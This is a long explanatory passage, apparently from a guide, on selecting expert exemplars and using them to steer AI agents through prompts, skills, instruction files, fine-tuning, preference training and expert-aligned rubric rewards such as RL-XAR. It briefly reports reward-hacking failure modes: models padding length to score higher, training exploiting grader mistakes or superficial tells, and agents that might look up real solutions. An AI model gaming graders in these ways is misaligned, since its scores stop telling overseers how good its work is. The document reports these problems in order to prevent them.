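Selection should start with the requests people actually make. The team sorts recent requests into kinds and gives each kind a share of the exemplars. Otherwise the set will reflect whatever the archive contains, and the agent may do one job well and the rest badly. When Raoof and colleagues took all their examples from the best single source, a set of software bugs, the agent solved 30.7% of similar problems but only 4.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. With the same number of examples drawn from four sources, it solved 29.3% and 8.2%, respectively.

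Variety can help even with the narrower job. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) reports that a varied set of about 30,000 examples gave 16.6% on a software benchmark, against 11.0% for the same number from one software dataset, though that dataset included repeats. But going from eight sources to sixteen lowered Raoof and colleagues' scores on all three benchmarks.

The set also needs hard and borderline cases, because easy successes leave out the decisions that the agent is most likely to get wrong. One way to find useful cases is to let an agent try each task several times. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with software problems and kept those that the models solved only some of the time. It dropped problems that the models never solved, but a human expert could write exemplars for those. *Terminal-World* (2026) found that removing failed attempts from the training data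 did more damage than using a smaller dataset, apparently because the failures came from harder tasks and showed how to recover from errors. When a promising attempt at a hard task fails, having an expert repair it may be better than discarding it.

An example of good work is more informative beside a near miss, a version that fails for one identifiable reason. If every exemplar has five headings and a confident tone, the exemplars alone don't show whether the headings, the tone or something else made them pass. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) paired each step in expert demonstrations with worse steps that the model had produced in the same situation. A small model trained this way on a quarter of the demonstrations did as well as one trained conventionally on all of them, and two to four worse alternatives per step were enough. But the good and bad versions need to be closely matched. *Terminal-World*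 found that penalising whole failed attempts made its agents worse, and much of what an agent does in a failed attempt may be sound.

The experts should also write a sentence or two on why they chose each exemplar, what its near miss got wrong, and any flaws the agent should ignore. These notes keep accidental features out of the standard and let a later editor replace an exemplar without losing its purpose. Experts need some prompting to write them, because they leave out what seems obvious. In *DoGBench* (2026), software maintainers wrote criteria for judging documentation, and AI agents separately wrote their own. Of 137 criteria the maintainers had left out, 76 were routine checks that reviewers rarely mention. When experts saw the agents' criteria, they often agreed with ones they hadn't thought of.

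Published work needs a further check because the model may have memorised it. The agent might then do well on that topic by recalling the text, and a test would overstate its ability. A simple check is to give the model the opening paragraph and see whether it continues almost word for word. Even if it doesn't, it may have seen the text before, so work that is unpublished or more recent than the model's training data is safer for testing. The agent also shouldn't be able to look up the answer. Song and colleagues blocked commands that would have let their agents find the real solution in a project's history.

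Finally, some exemplars should go into the held-out set before the team adjusts the agent, so that the team doesn't mistake the agent's copying for a general skill. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues used 50 requests to decide which version of the model to keep and 300 others for the final comparison.

### Forty briefings

Suppose the invented policy institute expands its twelve exemplars to forty. It sorts last year's requests into four kinds and allots the briefings like this:

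| Kind of briefing | Share of requests | Exemplars | For the agent | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a new study | 40% | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Comparison of policy options | 30% | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Answer to an urgent question | 20% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Background on an unfamiliar topic | 10% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 100% | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Strict proportion to requests would give 16, 12, 8 and 4 examples. The agent already summarises studies well, so the institute shifts four examples from summaries to urgent answers and background briefings, where the agent fails more often. The archive has few urgent answers because staff used to give them by phone, so the editors write several new ones.

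Ten of the thirty exemplars for the agent are paired with a near miss, a similar version that was rejected. In one pair, both versions describe the same small study of school meals, but the rejected one recommends a national programme and the accepted one recommends a larger trial. In a note, the editor explains that the difference that matters is the size of the recommendation, and that the agent can ignore the unusually long introduction.

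The original twelve exemplars all go into the thirty, since the agent has already seen some of them. The ten held-back briefings are recent and unpublished. They complement the twenty topics the institute set aside earlier, which have no human briefings for comparison. The agent gets the ten original requests, and the editors judge its drafts and the human briefings without knowing which is which. If the editors pass only eight of the human briefings, it would be unreasonable to expect all ten of the agent's drafts to pass. Two or three briefings of each kind are too few to compare the kinds, but they could reveal a gross failure.

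Suppose that all forty examples come from the first editor's files. This editor mostly handles health policy, likes to open with a statistic, and accepts a cautious recommendation when the evidence is thin. The agent learns all of this as one standard. It opens a briefing on a naval treaty with an irrelevant statistic and makes a recommendation where the second editor would want none.

The test would not reveal the problem, because the ten held-back briefings come from the same files. The first editor might pass nine of the agent's ten drafts, while the other two editors pass only four of ten on topics from their own files. LIMA had a milder version of this problem. Zhou and colleagues had one group of researchers write training requests and another write test requests, but the groups had talked beforehand, and some shared assumptions appeared in both sets.

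The institute can avoid this by including briefings from all three editors in both the thirty and the ten, and by having a second editor judge each briefing without seeing the first editor's verdict. Where the editors disagree about thin evidence, it can label each exemplar with the kind of reader it suits, so the agent doesn't have to guess why one briefing makes a recommendation and another doesn't.

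## Showing the examples to the agent or training on them

A team can put its exemplars in the prompt, turn them into written guidance, or train the model on them. Prompts and guidance are easy to change. Training takes more effort, but it can alter behavior that instructions barely affect.

### Examples in the prompt

A model treats in-context examples as part of the text it has to continue, so it tends to write something that would fit after them. Putting exemplars in the prompt needs no training, and replacing one takes a minute. However, the model has to process the exemplars again for each task. Four two-page briefings might add 5,000 tokens to a prompt, and thirty might add 40,000.

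A few scored examples improved the predictions for all nine of Lin and colleagues' experts, but adding more doesn't always help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to twenty excerpts per author in a test of style imitation and got the best results with five. This may be because later excerpts add little about the style and make the prompt harder for the model to use.

The typical failure is copying the wrong thing. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which a nearby example suggested one answer and the rule behind the examples gave another. About a third of the models tended toward the copied answer, and those that tended toward the rule's answer were generally more accurate. The test was artificial, but an agent with the same tendency might open a briefing with a statistic only because the last exemplar did. This is another reason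 to include the editors' notes on each exemplar.

A team with a larger collection can have a program retrieve the few exemplars most similar to each new request. This keeps the prompt short, but somebody has to maintain the collection, and the method works badly when nothing in it is relevant. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes two translation tasks in which a model had trained with similar examples in its prompts and then received random ones. The model copied one of the example translations word for word instead of translating the sentence it was given. A model that had trained with a mixture of similar and dissimilar examples translated the sentence. Two cases are too few to tell how common the problem is, but it may be worth checking what the agent does with a request unlike any in the collection.

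Searching for exemplars by subject can also miss the most useful one. For a new request about a small study of school buses, that may be the briefing that handled a small study of school meals cautiously, rather than another briefing about buses. Searching the editors' notes along with the briefings would make the search more likely to find it.

### Written guidance

Guidance states what the exemplars have in common, so the agent doesn't have to work it out. It usually takes the form of a skill or an instruction file. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes templates, worked examples or small programs. The agent sees a one-line description of each skill and opens the ones it needs. An instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, describes one software project, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. Experts have to spend time writing both and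 keeping them up to date.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of skills, *SkillsBench*. They collected 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science, each with automatic tests and a set of skills that people had selected and reviewed. They ran 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps. Each combination tried every task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

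The gains were largest where the agent lacked a specialist procedure. In one task, agents had to find flood-risk stations from river data. Without the skill, they made up their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the probability distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and explained how to calculate it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. Natural science gained 29 points overall, while software engineering gained 12 and mathematics 10, probably because the models' training had already covered more of how to do that work.

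Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skills. One session wrote the guidance without solving the task, and a new session then attempted the task with only that guidance:

| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
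| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The model-written guidance failed for mundane reasons, which don't show that models can't write useful guidance. In ten of twelve Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the guidance. With Claude Code, writing the guidance sometimes used up the effort that the task needed. Some guidance was also confidently wrong. One agent insisted in its file that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and later runs followed it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. That example is doubtful, though, because the test has since been changed and now accepts the millimetre reading.

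The agents also wrote their guidance from the task description, without exemplars or expert corrections. The check for human authorship covered the task instructions but not the curated skills, so AI may have helped write some of the skills too. The experiment therefore compares guidance that people had vetted with guidance that nobody had. It gives a good reason to have an expert read what a model drafts, but little evidence of how well a model could summarise thirty good briefings.

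Short guidance did better than long guidance. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19 points, compared with 10 for tasks with four or more. Tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for those with shorter documents. However, only five tasks had the longest documentation, and the study compared different tasks rather than long and short versions of the same guidance. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by prescribing an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Li and colleagues propose stating when the guidance doesn't apply and giving a simpler fallback.

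The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than most teams should expect. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence on skills comes from tests where somebody has already picked the right one, while a working agent must choose from whatever its users have installed. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested public software skills on real projects and found that only a few helped. The best skill raised performance by 17.7 points. The worst lowered it by 17.0 points because agents followed the skill's template even where the task explicitly asked for something else.

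Instruction files have had smaller effects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects that had no such file and 138 tasks from less familiar projects whose developers had written one. Files written by the models lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. The models' files raised the cost of running the agents by 20–23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

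The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise almost never. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the project. But the project overviews in many files didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner, apparently because they could navigate the project without them.

Other results are mixed. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) describes conflicting findings on both success and cost, and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the files saved time and tokens. Outdated files are also a risk, since *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents may believe them over the actual code.

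Gloaguen and colleagues' study counts a task as a success if the tests pass, which is its main weakness as evidence about quality. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many fixes that passed the tests, partly for poor style and for ignoring the project's conventions. A good instruction file is supposed to prevent those faults, but tests would rarely detect the improvement. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping the files for unusual conventions and leaving out anything the agent could read elsewhere in the project.

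### Fine-tuning on the exemplars

Fine-tuning makes the exemplars themselves more probable. For a request x and an exemplar y made up of n tokens, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log P(y | x) = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

P(y | x) is the probability that the model would write exactly y in response to the request x. The exemplar's tokens are y₁, y₂, …, and each term is the log-probability of one token given the request and the tokens before it. If an exemplar had three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the exemplar's probability would be 0.01 and the loss would be about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss across all the exemplars.

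The formula has no term for quality, which is why Stiennon and colleagues object that imitation copies faults along with merits and treats a false fact as no worse than a different choice of synonym. The model can also memorise the exemplars if there are few of them and it is trained on them too much. But after training, the prompt no longer needs to contain the exemplars, so each use costs less.

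The best evidence that fine-tuning can convey something prompts miss comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who compared human and AI imitations of famous authors. The 50 authors included the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, and each imitation was at most 450 words long. The 28 human writers each received twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt.

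For the fine-tuning condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into excerpts of 250–650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each excerpt, and the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the excerpts from their descriptions. They excluded the original passages that the writers and models had to imitate from the training data. The writers were also the trained readers, but they never judged their own passages.

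| Question and readers | Prompted AI: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained writers | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fidelity to style, trained writers | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fidelity to style, general readers | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so a ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI passage about three times in four. The percentages for prompted AI are approximate conversions of these ratios. The reversal among the trained writers is still very large, from choosing the AI passage for quality about a quarter of the time to choosing it more often than not. *Can Good Writing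 Be Generative?* (2026), which analyses the same preferences by majority vote, found that the gap between the two groups of readers on quality shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7.

Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that prompting couldn't. An AI-writing detector recognised 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between how detectable a prompted passage was and how much the trained writers disliked it, but almost none after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of only $81 per author, although turning that output into a publishable book would take a lot of editing.

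The two conditions differed in more than the method. The prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30 authors, with one passage each. The fine-tuned models had also seen each author's complete works, while the prompted models had seen only twenty excerpts. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises several earlier comparisons for similar imbalances in models or numbers of examples. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results, since authors with longer collected works weren't any easier to imitate. But nobody in the experiment compared the prompted and fine-tuned passages directly, and the experiment can't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do from a prompt.

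Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it had already memorised. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap between their AI passages and the originals, but *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) looked for overlap across whole books and found that fine-tuning on novels led models to reproduce copyrighted text verbatim, although the same models refused to do so when asked directly. Some of the models tested were trained only on Haruki Murakami's work and then asked to write passages from other authors' books. A team that fine-tunes on published work should therefore search the output for long matches with existing texts, including texts outside its training set.

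### Training on preferences

Imitation gives the model good work to copy but no bad work to avoid. Preference training uses both. Its usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

objective = average of r(x, y) − β × D(P‖P₀)

Here y is an answer that the model itself writes to request x, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. P is the model in training and P₀ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖P₀), measures how far apart they are. It is the average of log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] over the answers the model writes, so it is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the new model more often gives answers that were rare under the old one. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. A high β keeps the model close to its starting point, while a low β allows larger changes that increase the reward, including changes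 that exploit mistakes in it.

The classic way to do this, as with InstructGPT, is to train a separate model to predict people's preferences and then use its scores as the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that trains on pairs of answers directly. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

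P*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

P* is the best possible model, exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models: r(x, y) = β log [P*(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Z(x) part is the same for any two answers to the same request, so it disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. As in Christiano and colleagues' work with the robot, the difference in reward predicts which answer a person will prefer. DPO therefore minimises this loss:

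loss = −log σ(β log [P(y₊ | x) / P₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [P(y₋ | x) / P₀(y₋ | x)])

The preferred answer is y₊ and the rejected one is y₋. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Before training, P equals P₀, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred briefing four times as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable. The expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59.

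DPO needs no separate reward model, and the invented institute's ten near misses are already in the right form for it. The usual failure is that the model learns an accidental difference between the answers. For example, if the accepted briefing is longer in most pairs, the model can easily lower the loss by favoring longer briefings.

If a grader can score new work, the model can train on its own drafts. Many teams do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model writes a group of drafts for the same request, and the grader scores each one. Each draft's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four drafts score 4, 6, 6 and 8, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the tokens of the best draft more probable and those of the worst less probable,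 with a limit on how far each update can go. If all four drafts get the same score, their advantages are all zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

Earlier methods needed another large model to estimate how much reward to expect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by instead using the average reward for a group of answers to the same request, but it usually needs many more answers per request. For a fuzzy task, the grader is the bigger problem, because thousands of drafts give the model many chances to learn whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

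### Making preference pairs from a few demonstrations

Most individuals will never produce thousands of comparisons. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that works with fewer than ten demonstrations. DITTO assumes that the expert's demonstration is better than anything the model writes for the same request. Each attempt by the model can then be paired with the demonstration as a preference comparison, without anyone having to judge it.

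DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on the demonstrations. The model then writes several attempts at each of the same requests, and DPO trains it to prefer the demonstrations. The improved model writes new attempts, and the process repeats. In each batch, 70% of the pairs rank a demonstration above a current attempt, and 20% rank a demonstration above an attempt from an earlier version of the model. The other 10% rank a later version's attempt above an earlier version's, on the assumption that the model is improving. With thirty briefings and ten attempts at each, the institute would have 300 pairs after one pass.

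Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO with 16 people, many of them doctoral students who were used to writing prompts. Each person supplied four example emails, two for each of two tasks, and later compared outputs for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO, using a model with 7 billion weights, won 68.8% of its comparisons, while plain fine-tuning of the same model won 55.5%. GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, won 51.6% with the four emails in its prompt, 46.9% with a prompt the person had written and refined, and 27.3% with neither. People apparently found it slightly easier to show GPT-4 what they wanted than to describe it, though with 16 participants the gap between those two results could be chance.

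DITTO did worse without fresh attempts. In separate tests on bloggers' and email writers' styles, judged by GPT-4, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when all the attempts came from the start of training. Christiano and colleagues found a similar effect with Pong. More than six repetitions made the results worse, probably because the model was fitting the few demonstrations too closely.

DITTO's assumption that the demonstrations are better than the model's own attempts is less safe now than it was in 2024. Judges in Stiennon and colleagues' study already tended to prefer a model's summaries to the human ones. If the demonstrations are worse, DITTO trains the model to prefer the worse text. The method makes most sense for personal style, where the expert's own version is right almost by definition. For a research briefing, an editor should first check that the exemplars are better than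 the agent's current drafts.

A newer method trains a model to respond as it would with examples in its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), one copy of a model sees a demonstration in its prompt and another copy doesn't. The second copy writes its own answers, and training makes its predictions match the first copy's. The model learns what the demonstration would have changed but keeps its own way of expressing things. It can't learn more than it picks up from the prompt, so the method might not have helped with the novelists.

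### Choosing a method

Prompts full of good writing failed to satisfy trained writers, curated skills raised pass rates by half, and instruction files did almost nothing. Much of the difference probably depends on what the agent was missing. If it lacks a fact or a procedure, such as the standard method for estimating floods, a few sentences can supply it. If it can find the information itself, the same sentences only add cost. If the problem is a habit that affects every sentence, such as overusing clichés, changing the weights works better, because instructions and examples have to compete with everything the model learned in training.

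A team can find out which problem it has by reading failed drafts, but its options also depend on how many exemplars it has, whether it can train the model, and how often the standard changes. The numbers here are rough:

| Situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Up to about ten exemplars | Put three to five in the prompt, with a note on each |
| Dozens of exemplars, covering several kinds of work | Retrieve a few for each task and add a page of guidance that an expert has checked |
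| Hundreds of exemplars, access to the weights and a standard that will last for months | Fine-tune on the exemplars |
| Hundreds of matched pairs or a trustworthy grader, with the same access and stability | Train on preferences, usually after some fine-tuning |
| A standard that changes every few weeks | Stay with prompts and guidance, however many exemplars there are |

A stable personal style is an exception, because a method like DITTO can work with fewer than ten demonstrations if the team can train the model.

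Some suppliers are making it harder to fine-tune their models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Teams that want to train can instead download and keep open-weight models. But they have to train again if they switch to a much better model, whereas a folder of exemplars and a page of guidance will usually work with the new model straight away.

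The invented institute has thirty exemplars, ten near misses and three editors who are still working out their requirements, so it should not fine-tune the agent yet. For each request, it could give the agent four briefings of the same kind, the editors' notes on them, and half a page of guidance on the agent's recurring mistakes. If the editors' requirements become stable and the drafts still have the same unwanted tone whatever the prompt contains, fine-tuning would be worth trying once the archive has supplied enough briefings to train on.

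## Learning grading criteria from expert work

Training a model on its own drafts requires a score for every draft, and this can mean more drafts than experts can practically read. In RL-XAR, a method from researchers at Meta, a model writes 16 drafts for each of 2,244 writing tasks, or about 36,000 drafts in one pass. An editor who spent ten minutes on each draft would need about three years of full-time work to read them all.

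A grader can score every draft if it is shown what the experts want. It could compare each draft with an exemplar, but a good draft may differ from the exemplar in ways that don't matter. A rubric lists the features that matter, and an expert can read it and object to it.

### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using a separate rubric for each question. A stronger model read the question and a reference answer, then wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In one version of the method, a grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

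reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, such as 1.0 for an essential one and 0.3 for an optional one. Giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score worked slightly better.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because a rapid correction is risky. The rubric has one criterion for the formula and another for the lower dose. A rubric writer who had seen only the question might have left out the second. But an answer with a different, equally safe dose would lose marks.

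To measure what the reference answers contributed, Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score out of ten | 23.9% |
| Grader's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
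| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the rubric writer reference answers raised the score by about four points, and turning those answers into criteria worked better than showing them to the grader. A different rubric writer, GPT-4o, led to a score of 34.2% without references, so a better model can make up for part of what the exemplar supplies. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which probably favors a model trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, the best rubric method beat a grader's plain score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

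A model can write rubrics without any expert text. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) had a model list 15 to 20 qualities that a writing request seemed to call for, merge them into five to eight criteria, and describe what each score would look like. It then gave a small writing model the rubric before each task and trained it with rewards for meeting the criteria. The small model's score on WritingBench, a benchmark graded by another model, rose from 0.68 to 0.86. But these rubrics contain only what the rubric-writing model already treats as good writing, which is a problem if experts judge writing differently.

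### Graders that prefer model prose

Experts and models do seem to disagree. *Aligning Autoresearch*, the paper that introduces RL-XAR, removed a section from well-written computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged the published section against the replacement, without being told which was which, and preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which graded. The Meta team ran each comparison in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first text can't explain the result.

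Ordinary rubrics made the grading worse. When the rubrics came from a general prompt that GPT-5.6 wrote, the graders scored the model's section higher every time. The sample was small, since the percentages fit 33 and 44 out of 52 sections, but chance is unlikely to explain a result of 100%.

This could simply mean that the models wrote better sections, so human experts' opinions of similar work matter. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared literature reviews on AI topics they knew. AI systems won only 23.0% of decisive comparisons with human drafts. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, the researchers' choices put the human drafts first at 1,669 and GPT-5.2 second at 1,449. But a grader built on the model Qwen3-235B put GPT-5.2 first at 2,490 and the human drafts eighth out of ten at 310.

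Comparing the grader model with a second one wouldn't have revealed the error. The two agreed on 75% of overall verdicts, while the first agreed with the researchers on only 61%. The two graders apparently shared a bias, perhaps towards fluent and tidy prose.

The bias also appears where people see little difference. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares human and automatic ratings of 100 human stories and 100 AI stories on eleven qualities, such as originality and surprise. Human readers' ratings showed a statistically significant difference on only two qualities, both in favour of the AI stories. The automatic grader favoured the AI stories on all eleven and gave every AI story full marks on six. The study used only one automatic grader, so others may be less biased.

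Training a model on such a grader's judgments will move it further from the experts' standard. Zhao, Chen and colleagues largely corrected their grader by giving it earlier comparisons and the researchers' verdicts on them, along with research gaps that human authors had identified. Their method requires someone to collect the verdicts, while RL-XAR needs only the experts' writing.

### How RL-XAR works

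The name stands for Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics. Its main assumption is that good expert writing should score higher than a model's attempt at the same task, so if it doesn't, the rubric is wrong. The method has seven steps:

1. Split a piece of expert writing into a context and a continuation, such as a paper without its conclusion and the conclusion itself.
2. Have a model write its own continuation from the same context, at about the same length.
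3. Have a rubric writer, which is also a language model, read the context and draw up four to six weighted criteria. It follows a general prompt and sees neither continuation.
4. Have a grader score both continuations from 0 to 10 on each criterion.
5. Revise the general prompt so that its rubrics favour the expert text more, then repeat steps 3 to 5 several times and keep the best version.
6. Train the model, using scores on the new rubrics as its reward.
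7. Return to step 2 with the trained model, and stop when no revision can find a gap between it and the experts.

Each continuation gets this score:

score = L × (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

The s terms are the scores on the separate criteria, the w terms are their weights, and L is a penalty for the wrong length. L equals 1 when the text is 88–115% as long as the expert's, and falls to zero over a further 20%. The penalty is there because, in early experiments without a length limit, models wrote sections two or three times too long and scored higher for it. The revisions in step 5 are meant to maximise the average gap, which is the expert's score minus the model's.

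Step 5 could easily go wrong, because a rubric can separate human from model text without measuring quality, for example by penalising a word the model often uses. The Meta team therefore instructed the prompt-revising model to widen the gap between human and model scores "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". That model was given the scores, the criteria names and the grader's short explanations, worst cases first, but not the texts. Its guidance was limited to about 1,600 words, so it couldn't keep adding a rule for each failure.

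These precautions make shortcuts harder to find but can't rule them out. *Aligning Autoresearch* compares the method to a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to produce imitations while another learns to spot them. The second model can learn to spot imitations without learning what makes the originals good.

The first trial used 13 papers with four sections each. Eight papers guided the rubric revisions, and five were held out. Under the original rubrics, the experts averaged 3.4 on the held-out papers and the model Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 7.6. The experts moved ahead at the fourth revision, and their lead peaked at 2.8 points at the fifth. By the end, the experts' average had risen to 5.0 and the model's had fallen to 2.7.

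Most of the change therefore came from lower scores for the model. The experts still got only half marks, even though their papers had been the standard. This suggests that the rubrics captured more about what models do wrong than about what experts do well.

### From coverage to selection

The original prompt asked for criteria based on the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section must convey. This produced a checklist for each paper, which was easiest to satisfy by mentioning everything. Models wrote what the Meta team calls a "mini-paper" inside every section. The human authors lost marks for omitting details they had deliberately left for another section.

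The learned prompt nearly reverses this. It gives 35–40% of the weight to whether a section contains only what belongs there, 25–30% to selecting the right ideas, 15–20% to concision, and only 10–15% to precise detail. For example, an introduction should explain the gap in earlier research and outline the contribution, without describing the model's architecture. Leaving out something important counts in the author's favour if it belongs elsewhere in the paper.

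An experienced editor would recognise much of this, and the people who wrote the exemplars never had to put it into words. That's an advantage over the questionnaires in Lin and colleagues' study, where experts' descriptions of their own criteria mostly made predictions worse.

However, some of the learned rules are too strict. They forbid exact numerical results "beyond broad gains" in an abstract and any mention of the authors' own method in a related work section. Many good papers break both rules. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how people judge research summaries, some participants criticised human-written abstracts because they lacked numbers. The rules may describe what the 13 exemplars had in common, or they may overcorrect for models that overuse numbers.

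Comparison can also miss qualities that the expert and the model share. If both are equally accurate, accuracy doesn't help to tell them apart, so revisions to the criteria are unlikely to give it much weight. It is safer to keep separate criteria for anything the work must always get right, even if today's model already gets it right.

### Results in three kinds of writing

The Meta team trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, with GRPO. A much larger Qwen model graded the drafts during training, and GPT-5.6 graded the final tests, so the trained model couldn't benefit from having learned the habits of its test grader. The scores below are relative to the human text, which counts as 10:

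| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuations of novels | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

For papers, the team learned three sets of rubrics, trained a model on the first two, and reported each model's lowest score on any of the three. Taking the lowest score is a sensible precaution, but the third set is a fairer test because a model has an advantage on rubrics it has trained on. There, the trained model and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 9.6, and GPT-5.6 scored 9.4. The improvement over the untrained model, from 8.4 to 9.6, is still substantial, but the trained model no longer leads the best other models.

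The novels were public-domain works by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. The model read about 2,500 words and wrote the next 300. To reduce the chance that it was reciting the original, the team preferred each author's less popular books and dropped any passage a model could reproduce from memory. The large gain came after a single round, but the test used the same kind of rubric as the training.

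The Wikipedia result was much weaker. The exemplars came from articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated as good or featured. *Aligning Autoresearch* attributes the small gain partly to the grader used in training. That grader's scores for human and model text differed by only 1.1 points, while GPT-5.6's differed by 2.6. But the training grader's gap was also about half of GPT-5.6's on stories (2.2 points against 4.5), where training worked well.

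Missing knowledge is another plausible explanation. For a story, the model could take the characters and style from the preceding pages, and for a paper it had the rest of the paper, but for Wikipedia it had only an article title and a section heading. Even a reward that favours accurate facts can't easily teach a model facts it never learned about an obscure subject.

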